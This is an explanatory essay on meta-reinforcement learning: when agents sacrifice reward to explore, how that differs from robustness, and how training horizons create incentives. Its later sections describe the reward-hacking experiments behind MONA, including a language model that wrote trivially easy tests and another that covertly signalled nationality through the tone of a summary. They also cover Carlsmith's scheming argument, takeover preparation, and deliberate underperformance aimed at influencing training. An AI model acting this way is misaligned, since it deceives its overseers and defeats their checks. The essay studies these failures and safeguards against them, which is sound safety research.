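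Longer trials are more informative. Suppose training used trials of up to six episodes, where the lowest threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. With 20 episodes left, the threshold falls to about 5%, so at odds of 6% testing is slightly better, with an expected total of 10.13 against 10. An agent that searches would test here, but a network whose stored threshold levels off at 14% would not.

The nearest published experiment is by Mikulik and colleagues, who trained networks on 20-step episodes, then ran them for 30 steps and found that they still did well. But the standard Gittins index doesn't depend on how many pulls remain, so matching an agent that uses it doesn't show that a network takes the remaining pulls into account.

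Changing a payout is a harder test of stored foresight. With odds of 45% and three episodes left, testing earns an expected 1.90 and the safe arm 1.50. If the safe arm pays 0.8 instead of 0.5, testing earns 2.23 and the safe arm 2.40, so the agent should choose the safe arm. An agent trained only with a payout of 0.5 would have had no reason to learn this. The experimenter would have to vary the payout during training, so that the agent learns to read it, and then try values outside that range.

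None of these tests is decisive alone. A network may have learned the general shape of the threshold and extend it correctly to new values without any search. An agent that does search may fail because its model of the task is wrong. Extra computing time doesn't help in a bandit this simple, but it could help with the noisy arm from the earlier calculation, where the value of the first pull depends on what the agent decides afterwards. The most convincing evidence would combine a change in behaviour with an intervention on what the network represents.

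### Agents that write their plans down

Language-model agents seem to make this question easier to answer, because they often write out what they intend to do. An agent in a maze might write "I will use this attempt to check the left side" and then go left. This is an explicit plan to learn, but it may not have caused the move.

The sentence might be a stock phrase. Training data contains a lot of advice to explore before committing, and a model could repeat it whatever it does next. The model might also have decided to go left before it wrote anything, in which case the text only explains that choice. Training doesn't rule this out. In methods that credit written reflections with later reward, such as LaMer, the updates favour any text that comes before success, whether or not it describes the reason for the next action.

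But a model can also do the search in its writing. A model that writes "if this fails I have two attempts left, and then I would know that the code starts with red" is working through a future episode step by step, and its later words depend on that text. A network too small to look several episodes ahead in a single pass might manage it by writing out the steps.

Experimenters can apply the causal requirement of Bush and colleagues to written plans by removing the plan before the agent acts, or by replacing it with an equally plausible one that tells the agent to go right. If the agent goes left regardless, it didn't need the plan to make that choice. If it follows the new plan, the text can influence its choice, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because language models are trained to follow instructions in their context. Removing the plan tests whether the agent relied on the text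 it wrote.

Changing the number of attempts the agent has left would test whether its written plan guides its behaviour. An agent that plans to learn should stop exploring, and stop writing about what it will find out, when it knows that the attempt is its last. If the writing changes but the behaviour doesn't, the plan probably doesn't affect the behaviour. If the behaviour changes while the text still recommends exploration, the network is tracking the number of attempts left internally and not in the text.

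## How does this differ from robustness under distribution shift?

Several of the tests just described give an agent odds, payouts or trial lengths outside the range it trained on. Engineers use similar tests to check whether a system is robust, meaning that it still performs acceptably when conditions change. But an agent can be robust without ever giving up reward to learn, and one that does this well on familiar tasks can do badly on unfamiliar ones.

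### Robust and adaptive policies

A robust policy performs acceptably on every task without finding out which one it faces. An adaptive policy finds out and changes its behaviour accordingly, and it may have to give up reward to do so. In the two-arm bandit, always pulling the safe arm is a robust policy, because it collects 0.5 per episode on every task. Testing the uncertain arm first and then keeping the better arm is an adaptive one. With three episodes and 30% good tasks, their average rewards are:

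| Policy | First episode | Last episode | Whole trial | Trial on a good task | Trial on a bad task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (always safe) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Adaptive (test first) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who runs each policy for one episode will prefer the robust policy, even though the adaptive policy collects more reward over the whole trial. Jiang and colleagues found a similar reversal in MineSweeper, where LaMer trailed ordinary reinforcement learning on the first attempt but led within three attempts.

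The ranking also depends on whether the evaluator compares reward on the worst task or regret, which is the reward an agent misses by not knowing its task. On the worst task, the robust policy earns 1.50 and the adaptive policy 1.00. But the adaptive policy has the lower maximum regret, at 0.5 on bad tasks, compared with 1.5 on good tasks for the robust policy. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to keep regret low across a range of task distributions close to the training one. They point out that this encourages an agent to "explore and adapt more broadly", while standard robust training encourages it to act conservatively.

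The usual way to make a robot's policy robust is domain randomisation. Designers train the policy in a simulator and randomly vary properties such as friction and mass, hoping that the real robot's properties will fall within the range. According to *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), a narrow range may not prepare the policy for the real world, while a very wide one may make it conservative or prevent learning altogether. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) calls policies trained on wide ranges "robust but inefficient". For example, a robot that can't tell how slippery the floor is has to walk carefully on every floor.

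Memory can remove this limitation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more variation during training than policies without it, and transferred better to the real world. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and Hu (2021) proved bounds on how much reward a policy trained with randomisation loses compared with the best policy for the real world, and their results also highlight the importance of memory.

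For some collections of tasks, no robust policy exists. Suppose a boat's course error grows by 20% every second unless it steers, and its rudder may be wired correctly or backwards. A fixed rule that steers against the error works with one wiring and makes the error grow faster with the other. A controller with memory can turn the rudder once, detect which way the boat moves, and then steer correctly. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers collections of systems that no fixed linear rule based on the current state can stabilise, but that a controller that also uses recent history can.

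### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

An agent that gives up immediate reward to learn is unsure which familiar task it faces. In the two-arm bandit, it has learned in training that every task is either good or bad, and it can find out which with a single test. Under distribution shift, by contrast, the tasks an agent faces after training may come in different proportions from those in training, or they may be of a kind it has never met.

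Suppose that after training the agent meets a task where the uncertain arm gives 1 on the first pull and 0 on every later pull. An agent that treats the first result as final will stay with this arm and collect 1 point over ten episodes, while the robust policy collects 5. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a task with a prior probability of 0 keeps a probability of 0. After a 1 followed by a 0, the good and bad tasks also have a probability of 0, so the posterior is undefined. A trained network will still choose an arm, but nothing in its training determines which.

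According to *VariBAD* (2019), which introduced the method of that name, an agent will probably infer the task incorrectly if it is outside the training collection. Its policy then probably won't be able to interpret the unfamiliar belief that results. The paper suggests monitoring the agent's prediction errors, since large ones might reveal such a task.

*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their survey, describes a trade-off in meta-learning. Fitting the learning algorithm to the training tasks makes the agent learn faster on similar tasks, but it may generalise less well to others.

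A milder shift changes only the odds. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied how much reward an agent loses if its initial belief is wrong. For Thompson sampling, they proved that the difference from the same algorithm with the right belief is at most

2 × H² × ε × B

Here H is the number of pulls, ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any group of tasks, and B is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of two arms on the same task. In the two-arm bandit, B is 0.5. If the agent believes that 30% of tasks are good and the true share is 29%, the loss is at most 0.09 over three pulls and at most 1 over ten pulls. If the true share is 10%, the bound for three pulls is 1.8, which is uninformative because the average total payouts of two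 policies can't differ by more than 1.5.

Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that the H² factor can't be improved for the worst initial beliefs. Over a very long trial, an agent can usually recover from a wrong initial belief as long as it gives the true task some small probability, but a short trial leaves little time for that.

### A robot hand that adapts

Domain randomisation with memory combines robustness and adaptation. The best-known example is Dactyl, OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy trained entirely in simulation, with an algorithm that widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's mass by a factor of about four. The policy was a recurrent network and was not given these values.

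On the real hand, the best version averaged 26.8 of the 43 moves needed for a fully scrambled cube and completed the whole sequence in 2 of 10 attempts. A policy trained with a fixed, hand-chosen range averaged 1.8 moves. The hand also kept going when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, although they didn't measure how much these changes reduced its performance.

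To see whether the network learned about its conditions during use, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. Later flips took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers wiped the network's memory partway through, the next flip took longer and then the hand sped up again, but this slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of the trial. The researchers attribute the difference to the cube's starting position, which is random for the first flip and more convenient for later ones, so learning accounts for only part of the 1.6 seconds.

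They also trained probes to read physical properties from the network's memory. At the start of a trial, the probes could only guess whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but after a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. On a simpler task, turning a block, probes answered the same question with 68% accuracy for the policy trained on the narrowest range of conditions and 83% for the policy trained on the widest. More varied training was therefore associated with more learning during use.

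This is good evidence of adaptation but not of investment. The hand may learn the size of the cube simply by trying to flip it, and the first flip may be slow because the hand hasn't yet adapted to the conditions. Comparing a policy trained for a single flip with one trained for fifty, as suggested earlier for the maze agent, would test this.

### Hidden information from too little training

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can face hidden information even when it fully observes its environment and there is no distribution shift. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that shows where they are or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo.

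In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map. New maps are harder to read, and if the robot reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, looking through the windows is the better policy, although it was worse in every training zoo. The map shows where the otters are, but a robot with limited training doesn't know for certain how to read it, so their location is hidden in practice.

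Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a belief over possible worlds that fit the training experience. The best policy for new tasks is the Bayes-optimal policy for that belief. They prove that this policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every one of those worlds. Likewise, the display arm from the earlier bandit does not give the highest reward on any task.

In a second example, an agent guesses the label of an image and loses 1 point for every wrong guess until it gets the label right. A standard agent trained on a fixed set of images kept repeating the same wrong guess on new images, because in training the best guess never depended on earlier ones. Suppose the chances for three labels are 60%, 30% and 10%, and an episode allows at most 20 guesses. An agent that tries the labels in order of likelihood loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average, while one that always repeats the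 most likely label loses 0.4 × 20 = 8.

An agent that tries the labels in turn adapts to evidence without giving up immediate reward, since each guess is also the best one at that moment. Ghosh and colleagues measure performance over one test episode, so their agent has no later episode to learn for. They note that this favours policies that exploit quickly over those that explore thoroughly, such as Thompson sampling.

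The resulting practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with the combination of all four. It beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, the standard agent did worse on new levels than before any training, while LEEP avoided this decline.

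This argument narrows the gap between investment and robustness, because it turns some unfamiliar tasks into possibilities that an agent can investigate. A gap remains because the guarantee holds only if the designers' initial assumptions cover the real task, and the agent can't plan for a possibility those assumptions leave out.

### An exploration strategy in the wrong conditions

A learned exploration strategy can be wrong for the conditions in which the agent is used, even when the tasks look familiar. The simplest case is a trial shorter than those in training.

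Suppose an agent trains on the two-arm bandit with 30% good tasks and three episodes per trial, and learns to pull the uncertain arm first, which is the best policy there. It is then used on tasks that last a single episode. Its memory is empty at the first pull, just as it was in training, so the network receives the same input and makes the same choice. The agent collects 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, and the trial ends before it can use what it learned. It repeats the mistake on every new task because its memory starts empty each time and its weights no longer change.

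Telling the agent how many episodes are left doesn't necessarily help. If training used trials of three to six episodes, testing first was right in all of them, so the network could ignore the number without losing reward. It might still test when the number is 1. The training in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* included single-attempt trials, so its agent could learn what to do in that case. Rentschler and Roberts's agents could not, because their trials ended at random and without warning.

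An agent can also explore too little in a longer trial. One trained on two episodes per trial learns to always pull the safe arm, so over ten episodes it collects 5.00 instead of 6.15. In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on 50 steps with an unfamiliar partner performed stably over 500. This shows that the agent was robust to the longer trial, but not that it used the extra time to learn more.

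The agent trained on three episodes tests first and then keeps the arm that looked better. The table gives its average total under several changes.

| Conditions of use | Tests first | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Only one episode | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10% of tasks are good | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 60% of tasks are good | 2.20 | 1.50 |
| Uncertain arm gives −1 on bad tasks | 0.90 | 1.50 |
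| Each episode draws a new good or bad task | 1.18 | 1.50 |

When mistakes are penalized more heavily, the agent finds out only by incurring the penalty. In this bandit, a penalty of just 0.15 on bad tasks is enough to make testing not worthwhile, but the agent would still test at the start of every trial.

In the last row, the information is out of date by the time the agent uses it, so after a 1 the agent stays with an arm that is now worth only 0.3. The robot hand had a related problem. It was more likely to fail after the researchers changed its simulated physics than after they wiped its memory, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest that it kept making movements suited to the old physics.

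### Looking in the wrong places

Ajay and colleagues describe a more damaging failure, in which agents explore only the places where targets appeared during training. They trained agents to find targets quickly within a region. When the targets came from a slightly larger region, the exploration failed, so the agents had nothing to adapt to.

Their analysis explains why this happens. For example, a target might be hidden in one of ten rooms. In each episode, the agent enters one room, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Once it finds the target, it returns to that room in every later episode. If it picks a room with probability d, it needs 1/d episodes on average to find a target there. It finds targets fastest on average if it picks each room with probability proportional to the square root of how often the target is there.

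Suppose that in training, five rooms held 99% of the targets and the other five held 1%. The table compares the best search strategy for that distribution with the best one for a world where the second five rooms hold 20%. The figures are the average number of episodes the agent takes to find the target.

| Search designed for | Target in a common room | Target in a rare room | Average with 1% in rare rooms | Average with 20% in rare rooms |
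|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in rare rooms | 5.5 | 54.7 | 6.0 | 15.4 |
| 20% in rare rooms | 7.5 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 |

The broader search is slower under the training conditions and much faster after the shift. An agent trained to handle more shift therefore adapts more slowly when there is none. In the extreme case, if some rooms never contain a target during training, the agent may never look there.

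Ajay and colleagues train several policies, each for a different amount of shift, instead of choosing one compromise. At test time, a bandit algorithm picks which policy to run for each whole trial. With enough trials, it settles on the policy that suits the new conditions. This adds another layer of exploration, because early trials may go to policies that fit poorly.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar tasks

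*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) found the same dependence on training coverage in a simple navigation problem. An agent trained on targets in all four directions adapted easily to any target, but one whose training targets didn't cover the test targets failed to generalise.

Results on larger problems are mixed. In *METTA* (2026), an agent that keeps updating a neural memory during use generalised much better than RL² to families of simulated robot-arm tasks that neither had trained on. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on six kinds of small grid task still improved on four new kinds. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a single policy for racing cars, which infers how each car handles from its recent history, matched or outperformed existing methods in unfamiliar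 conditions. LaMer also kept its lead on household chores it hadn't trained on.

Other work found that adapting can hurt performance. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) tested MetaLight, a traffic-light controller that adjusts its weights to new traffic. MetaLight did well in the morning and midday peaks, but a controller that didn't adapt did better in the evening peak, when traffic differed most from the other two. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites a comparison by Ma and colleagues in which learned optimisation methods failed on unfamiliar problems while classical algorithms remained reliable.

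Researchers disagree partly because they differ on what counts as unfamiliar. A new arrangement of familiar objects is a much smaller change than a new rule about how objects behave. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier tests often used tasks similar to the training tasks.

Good scores on unfamiliar tasks also don't show that an agent gave up immediate reward to learn for later episodes. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent reached a high score within its first episode on unfamiliar tasks and stayed there, so its scores show no obvious sign that it gave up reward early on.

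An experimenter could take an agent that gives up early reward on familiar tasks when more episodes follow, then test on unfamiliar tasks whether it still does so and whether it still earns enough extra reward in later episodes to make up for the loss.

### Failing to learn and learning the wrong thing

In all these cases, the agent explores badly or misuses what it finds. In his essay *What is inner alignment?*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike uses the two loops of RL² to describe a different kind of failure, inner misalignment, in which a mesa-optimiser pursues a goal other than the one its designers wanted.

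Leike changes the set-up so that only the outer loop receives rewards, at the end of each training trial. Within a trial, the agent sees observations but no rewards. To do well, it has to learn which observations go with high reward, so its network comes to contain something like a reward function of its own. Leike calls the agent inner misaligned if this implicit reward function doesn't match the desired one on a task it meets after training.

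The set-up is less artificial than it sounds, since the search agent of Xiao and colleagues also works without feedback after training.

Leike's main example comes from Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who trained an agent to reach a gem in mazes. The gem was always yellow. When they later gave the agent a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went to the star. Both "reach gems" and "reach yellow things" matched its training, and it generalised by colour.

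Now suppose an agent with two attempts in each maze had learned the same preference. It might search the maze thoroughly in its first attempt, giving up time to find the star, and walk straight to it in the second. It would explore and remember perfectly but still earn nothing. Another agent might earn nothing because of a capability failure, such as searching only the corner where gems used to be when the maze is larger than any in training.

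Capability failures and goal failures look the same in the scores but differ in the behaviour. An agent with a capability failure wanders or stops trying, and it may improve with more attempts or better exploration. An agent with a goal failure reaches the wrong object more quickly on each attempt, and better exploration makes it more effective at getting something its designers didn't want. A robust policy can also have the wrong goal, but it doesn't give up reward to find better ways of pursuing that goal.

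Leike's definition doesn't fully separate these cases. In his toy example, each pull of a bandit returns a list of numbers, and a fixed function turns the numbers into a hidden reward. The agent's network approximates that function, and may do so poorly for numbers outside the training range. Under his definition, such errors would count as misalignment even if they were random and the agent had no consistent wrong goal. To show a goal failure in the stronger sense, an experimenter would have to find that the agent's choices across several tasks fit one alternative goal, as the choice of yellow objects did.

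If the agent can see rewards during use, it could correct itself. In the maze, it could try the red gem after the star earned nothing. Whether it does depends on whether training ever required it to revise its estimate of what is rewarded. If yellow objects had always been rewarded, training gave it no incentive to learn this.

Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks if the designers have a reward function they trust for those tasks. They would also need to detect the shift in time and, where mistakes are serious, keep the agent from exploring dangerously before the retraining takes effect. He adds that the agent may cause the shift itself. In his example, a game-playing model's toxic language drives away some users, and those who remain choose different games, whose goals the model may misunderstand.

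## Can an agent invest in ways its designers did not intend?

The game-playing model in Leike's example drives some of its users away, which changes the tasks it gets later. It does this by accident, but an agent could learn to cause such changes if its training rewarded it for the results. Whether training does so depends on how long after an action a reward can still reinforce that action, and designers can be wrong about that.

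### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is the unit that designers pick because it seems natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training penalises the agent for ignoring the consequences. It can be much shorter than the training run but not longer, since a run from January to July can't penalise an agent for ignoring what happens a year later.

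In the maze task of Duan and colleagues, each attempt is intuitively an episode, but training rewards the agent over both attempts. Duan and colleagues chose this longer period deliberately. The risk is that designers assume the agent is rewarded over one intuitive episode when the period is actually different.

In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers treat each day as an episode. Suppose a simple policy-gradient algorithm credits each choice only with the reward received that day. If the previous day's agent gave, taking earns 11 points and giving earns 10. If it didn't, taking earns 1 and giving earns 0. Taking earns 1 point more in both cases, so the agent learns to take. The 10 points from giving arrive the next day, so training credits them to the next day's choice.

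Carlsmith says he is unsure of the details. For example, if an update grows with how far the reward exceeds expectations, it might strengthen a policy that tends to produce good days. He recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on AI systems that pursue whatever training selects for, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, a transcript can contain two episodes, for instance if a model does some work and then earns a separate reward for confessing its mistakes. Several transcripts can also form one episode if they share a reward.

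### How the rewarded period grows

Persistent memory lets an early action affect later reward, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the period over which the agent is rewarded. If the designers later change the return to include other episodes, the agent already has a memory to use. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes language agents that have both this memory and such a return. They keep strategies and self-correction rules from earlier episodes, and reward from later episodes helps determine which of these persist.

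Computing the return over several attempts directly lengthens the period over which training rewards the agent, although the terminology can hide this. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a language-model agent works on a question in several stretches, and the method condenses its context between them. The paper calls each stretch an episode. Training computes the reward from the last stretch, which contains the answer, and gives the same reward to all the earlier ones. Someone who knew only that training uses short episodes would underestimate how far ahead the rewarded outcome can be.

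Selection between whole agents can also lengthen the period. Carlsmith imagines designers who train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. Even if each update within a game depends only on that game, the final choice favours an agent that plays worse in earlier games in order to play better in the last one. He expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from the updates. Researchers also apply it when they try several algorithms and keep the best one, but he considers that effect weak enough to ignore.

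He gives two less obvious cases. If designers edit the reward of an old episode, they may extend the rewarded period to the time of the edit. And although a language model learns to predict one token at a time, training also shapes its computation at each token to help with later ones, so treating each token as a separate episode would be a mistake.

### A game against one's earlier self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection between agents has this effect. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they asked which changes to training would reveal one.

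Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| Choice in the last round | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Training used a discount of zero, so each round was its own episode. A learner passes the test if it defects, because this shows that it ignores later rounds, as its designers intended.

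The agent's policy is one adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting, and the agent can't see its previous choice. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients almost always passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of rounds, it replaces the worst 20% of the learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It ranked the learners only by their reward in the latest round. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards and the discount had not changed.

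A learner that cooperates with probability p in every round earns p − 0.5p − 0.5 = 0.5p − 0.5 on average. The ordinary update compares the two choices within a round, where cooperating earns 0.5 less than defecting. The selection step compares whole learners, and one that always cooperates scores 0.5 more than one that always defects, because its last round benefits from the round before. Frequent selection gives the comparison between learners more influence, and a large population is more likely to contain a few strong cooperators for selection to copy.

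Cooperation appeared even when selection took place after every round, so that later rounds seemingly could not affect it. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, and selection copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the second learner earns 0.5, but the first now earns −0.5, the lowest of the five, so selection replaces it with a copy of the second, which also defects. In the round after that, both defectors earn −0.5, and selection replaces one of them with a copy of a cooperator, so defection does not spread.

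Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without selection. It estimates the average reward of each choice. Because it usually repeats its last choice, it mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so its estimates drift towards 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. This happened only when it started with one invented memory of a defection that went badly. Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

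These agents don't invest under the working definition, because they have no memory and learn nothing by cooperating. The gain from their sacrifice is stored in the environment. But an agent with memory stores the gain from exploring in much the same way, so this kind of selection would probably favour exploration that the designers thought they had excluded.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy after each round. A cooperating learner still gives up 0.5, but the extra point goes to the learner that takes its place. Cooperators no longer score higher than their rivals, so selection stops favouring them.

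In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also made every Q-learning run pass.

The remedy failed in a more realistic test, a news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who don't like what they see visit less often. The learner's goal is to predict what each user will click, and it can raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by making users more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of user types also shifted faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, those trained with population-based training caused more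 of this shift above 60% accuracy and less below it.

Swapping learners between copies of the news service made no significant difference to the shift when combined with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this problem because each copy develops its own users, so a learner that moves between copies meets a different audience each time. The method therefore depends on the copies staying alike, which they won't if an agent can permanently change its environment. They also built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed it up, but not how often this happens in real services.

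### Training on single episodes as a safeguard

If a long rewarded period lets an agent benefit from changes its designers don't want, they can keep the period short. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI takeover that would need at least six months of preparation. An agent that cares only about reward within a shorter period gains nothing by helping, and might even gain by reporting it.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a theoretical agent based on this idea. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer that runs the agent, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode, so anything it caused outside the room would happen too late to affect that reward.

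In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version on single steps within an episode. Their concern is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way its designers would reject. Their method credits each step only with its own reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

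In one experiment, an agent in a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. This earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera facing the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead sacrifices reward by taking extra steps to block the camera with a box, then scores with both boxes. An agent trained with a short horizon pushes in only one box, as intended.

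The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its final reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with the new method, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, while the model trained with the new method did about as well as possible without that information.

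A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive of this kind. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), an agent can't learn during training to influence people in ways that take more steps than its horizon covers, and a shorter horizon leaves less time to benefit from influence. But some influence takes only one step, and sometimes a longer horizon removes an incentive that a short one creates. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does nothing against reward hacking that needs only one step.

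Training on short periods also doesn't guarantee an agent that cares only about short periods. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking for this reason. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent rewarded in training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Training does work against the longer-term goal if that goal leads the agent to sacrifice reward that training counts. In another of his examples, training would penalise a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century.

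### What the safeguard costs

In the bandit with a display arm, an agent trained on single episodes pulls the safe arm every time and collects 5.00 over ten episodes. An agent trained on the whole trial pulls the display arm first and collects 0.4 + 9 × 0.65 = 6.25.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns more generally that a naive version of short-horizon training might produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule them out for many uses. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still notice and correct. Agents trained with the method would also miss good strategies that no overseer foresees. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that such an agent would have found move 37, which the Go program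 AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol.

An approval score could restore some exploration. With two episodes left, an overseer who knows the odds in the bandit would calculate that the display raises the expected reward of the second episode from 0.50 to 0.65. The overseer would therefore add 0.15 to the display arm's 0.4, for a total of 0.55, which beats the safe arm's 0.5. The uncertain arm would get 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. The agent would learn to choose the display arm, which gives up less immediate reward for information than the uncertain arm does, without receiving any reward from the second episode.

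This works only if the overseer can judge in advance what the information is worth. Running the later episodes and measuring the gain would be easier, but that brings back the incentives the method is meant to remove. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model again learned to signal nationality to that copy.

Designers could also choose a horizon between the two extremes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts only the next M steps. A discount has no such cutoff, since at 0.6 an episode four attempts later still counts for 13%. If designers applied the cutoff to whole episodes, counting two later episodes would be enough to make testing the uncertain arm worthwhile in the two-arm bandit. Rewards beyond the cutoff still have some influence, because they shape the agent's next few actions, and those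 actions affect the reward that does count. In the camera experiment, longer horizons made tampering more common but tended to improve performance, especially when the approval scores were unreliable.

### Memory and weights

The agents in the bandits and mazes invest by storing what they learn in memory. They benefit before the trial ends, so training on whole trials directly selects for this behaviour. By contrast, an agent that performed badly on purpose to influence how training changes its weights would benefit only after the last reward counted in training, so it would need a goal that extends beyond that reward.

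A low early score alone is therefore not a sign of a hidden goal. If an agent is investing through its memory, its later scores should make up for the loss, and it should stop giving up reward when an experimenter tells it that the attempt is its last or that its memory will be wiped afterwards. Carlsmith adds that if the rewarded period covers only the task, an agent that cares only about reward within that period has no reason to score below its best on a task that designers can check.

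### What evaluations can miss

An evaluator who gives an investing agent one attempt may underestimate it, because the agent may spend the attempt exploring and hasn't yet learned anything about the task. Telling the agent it has only one attempt can stop the exploring, but the agent will still lack what it would have learned from earlier attempts. If users will let the agent keep its memory over twenty attempts, the evaluator has to test it over twenty attempts and report each score. This matters most when the evaluation is meant to show that an agent can't do something dangerous.

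Training over several episodes can also reward harmful trial and error. Suppose the uncertain arm in the two-arm bandit takes away x points on bad tasks instead of giving 0. Over n episodes, testing it once is worthwhile if

0.15 × (n − 1) − 0.2 > 0.7x

| Episodes in the trial | Largest penalty at which testing still pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.64 |
| 30 | 5.93 |

In longer trials, later gains can outweigh more harm. An agent trained on 30-episode trials would learn to risk a loss of 5 points on 70% of tasks, although the safe arm never gives more than 0.5. This agent takes the penalty into account, unlike Norman and Clune's explore policy. If the reward function omits a kind of harm, training treats x as 0, and the agent tests in every trial of three or more episodes.

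Single-episode training would prevent this test, but also the harmless one with the display arm. A narrower rule is to end the trial, and so cut off all later reward, as soon as an action does serious harm. Over ten episodes, testing the uncertain arm would then earn at most 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, compared with 5 for the safe arm, so the agent would learn to avoid it. Pulling the display arm first would still earn 6.25. The rule depends on designers recognising the harm when it happens, and it would not deter harm that appears only after the trial has ended.
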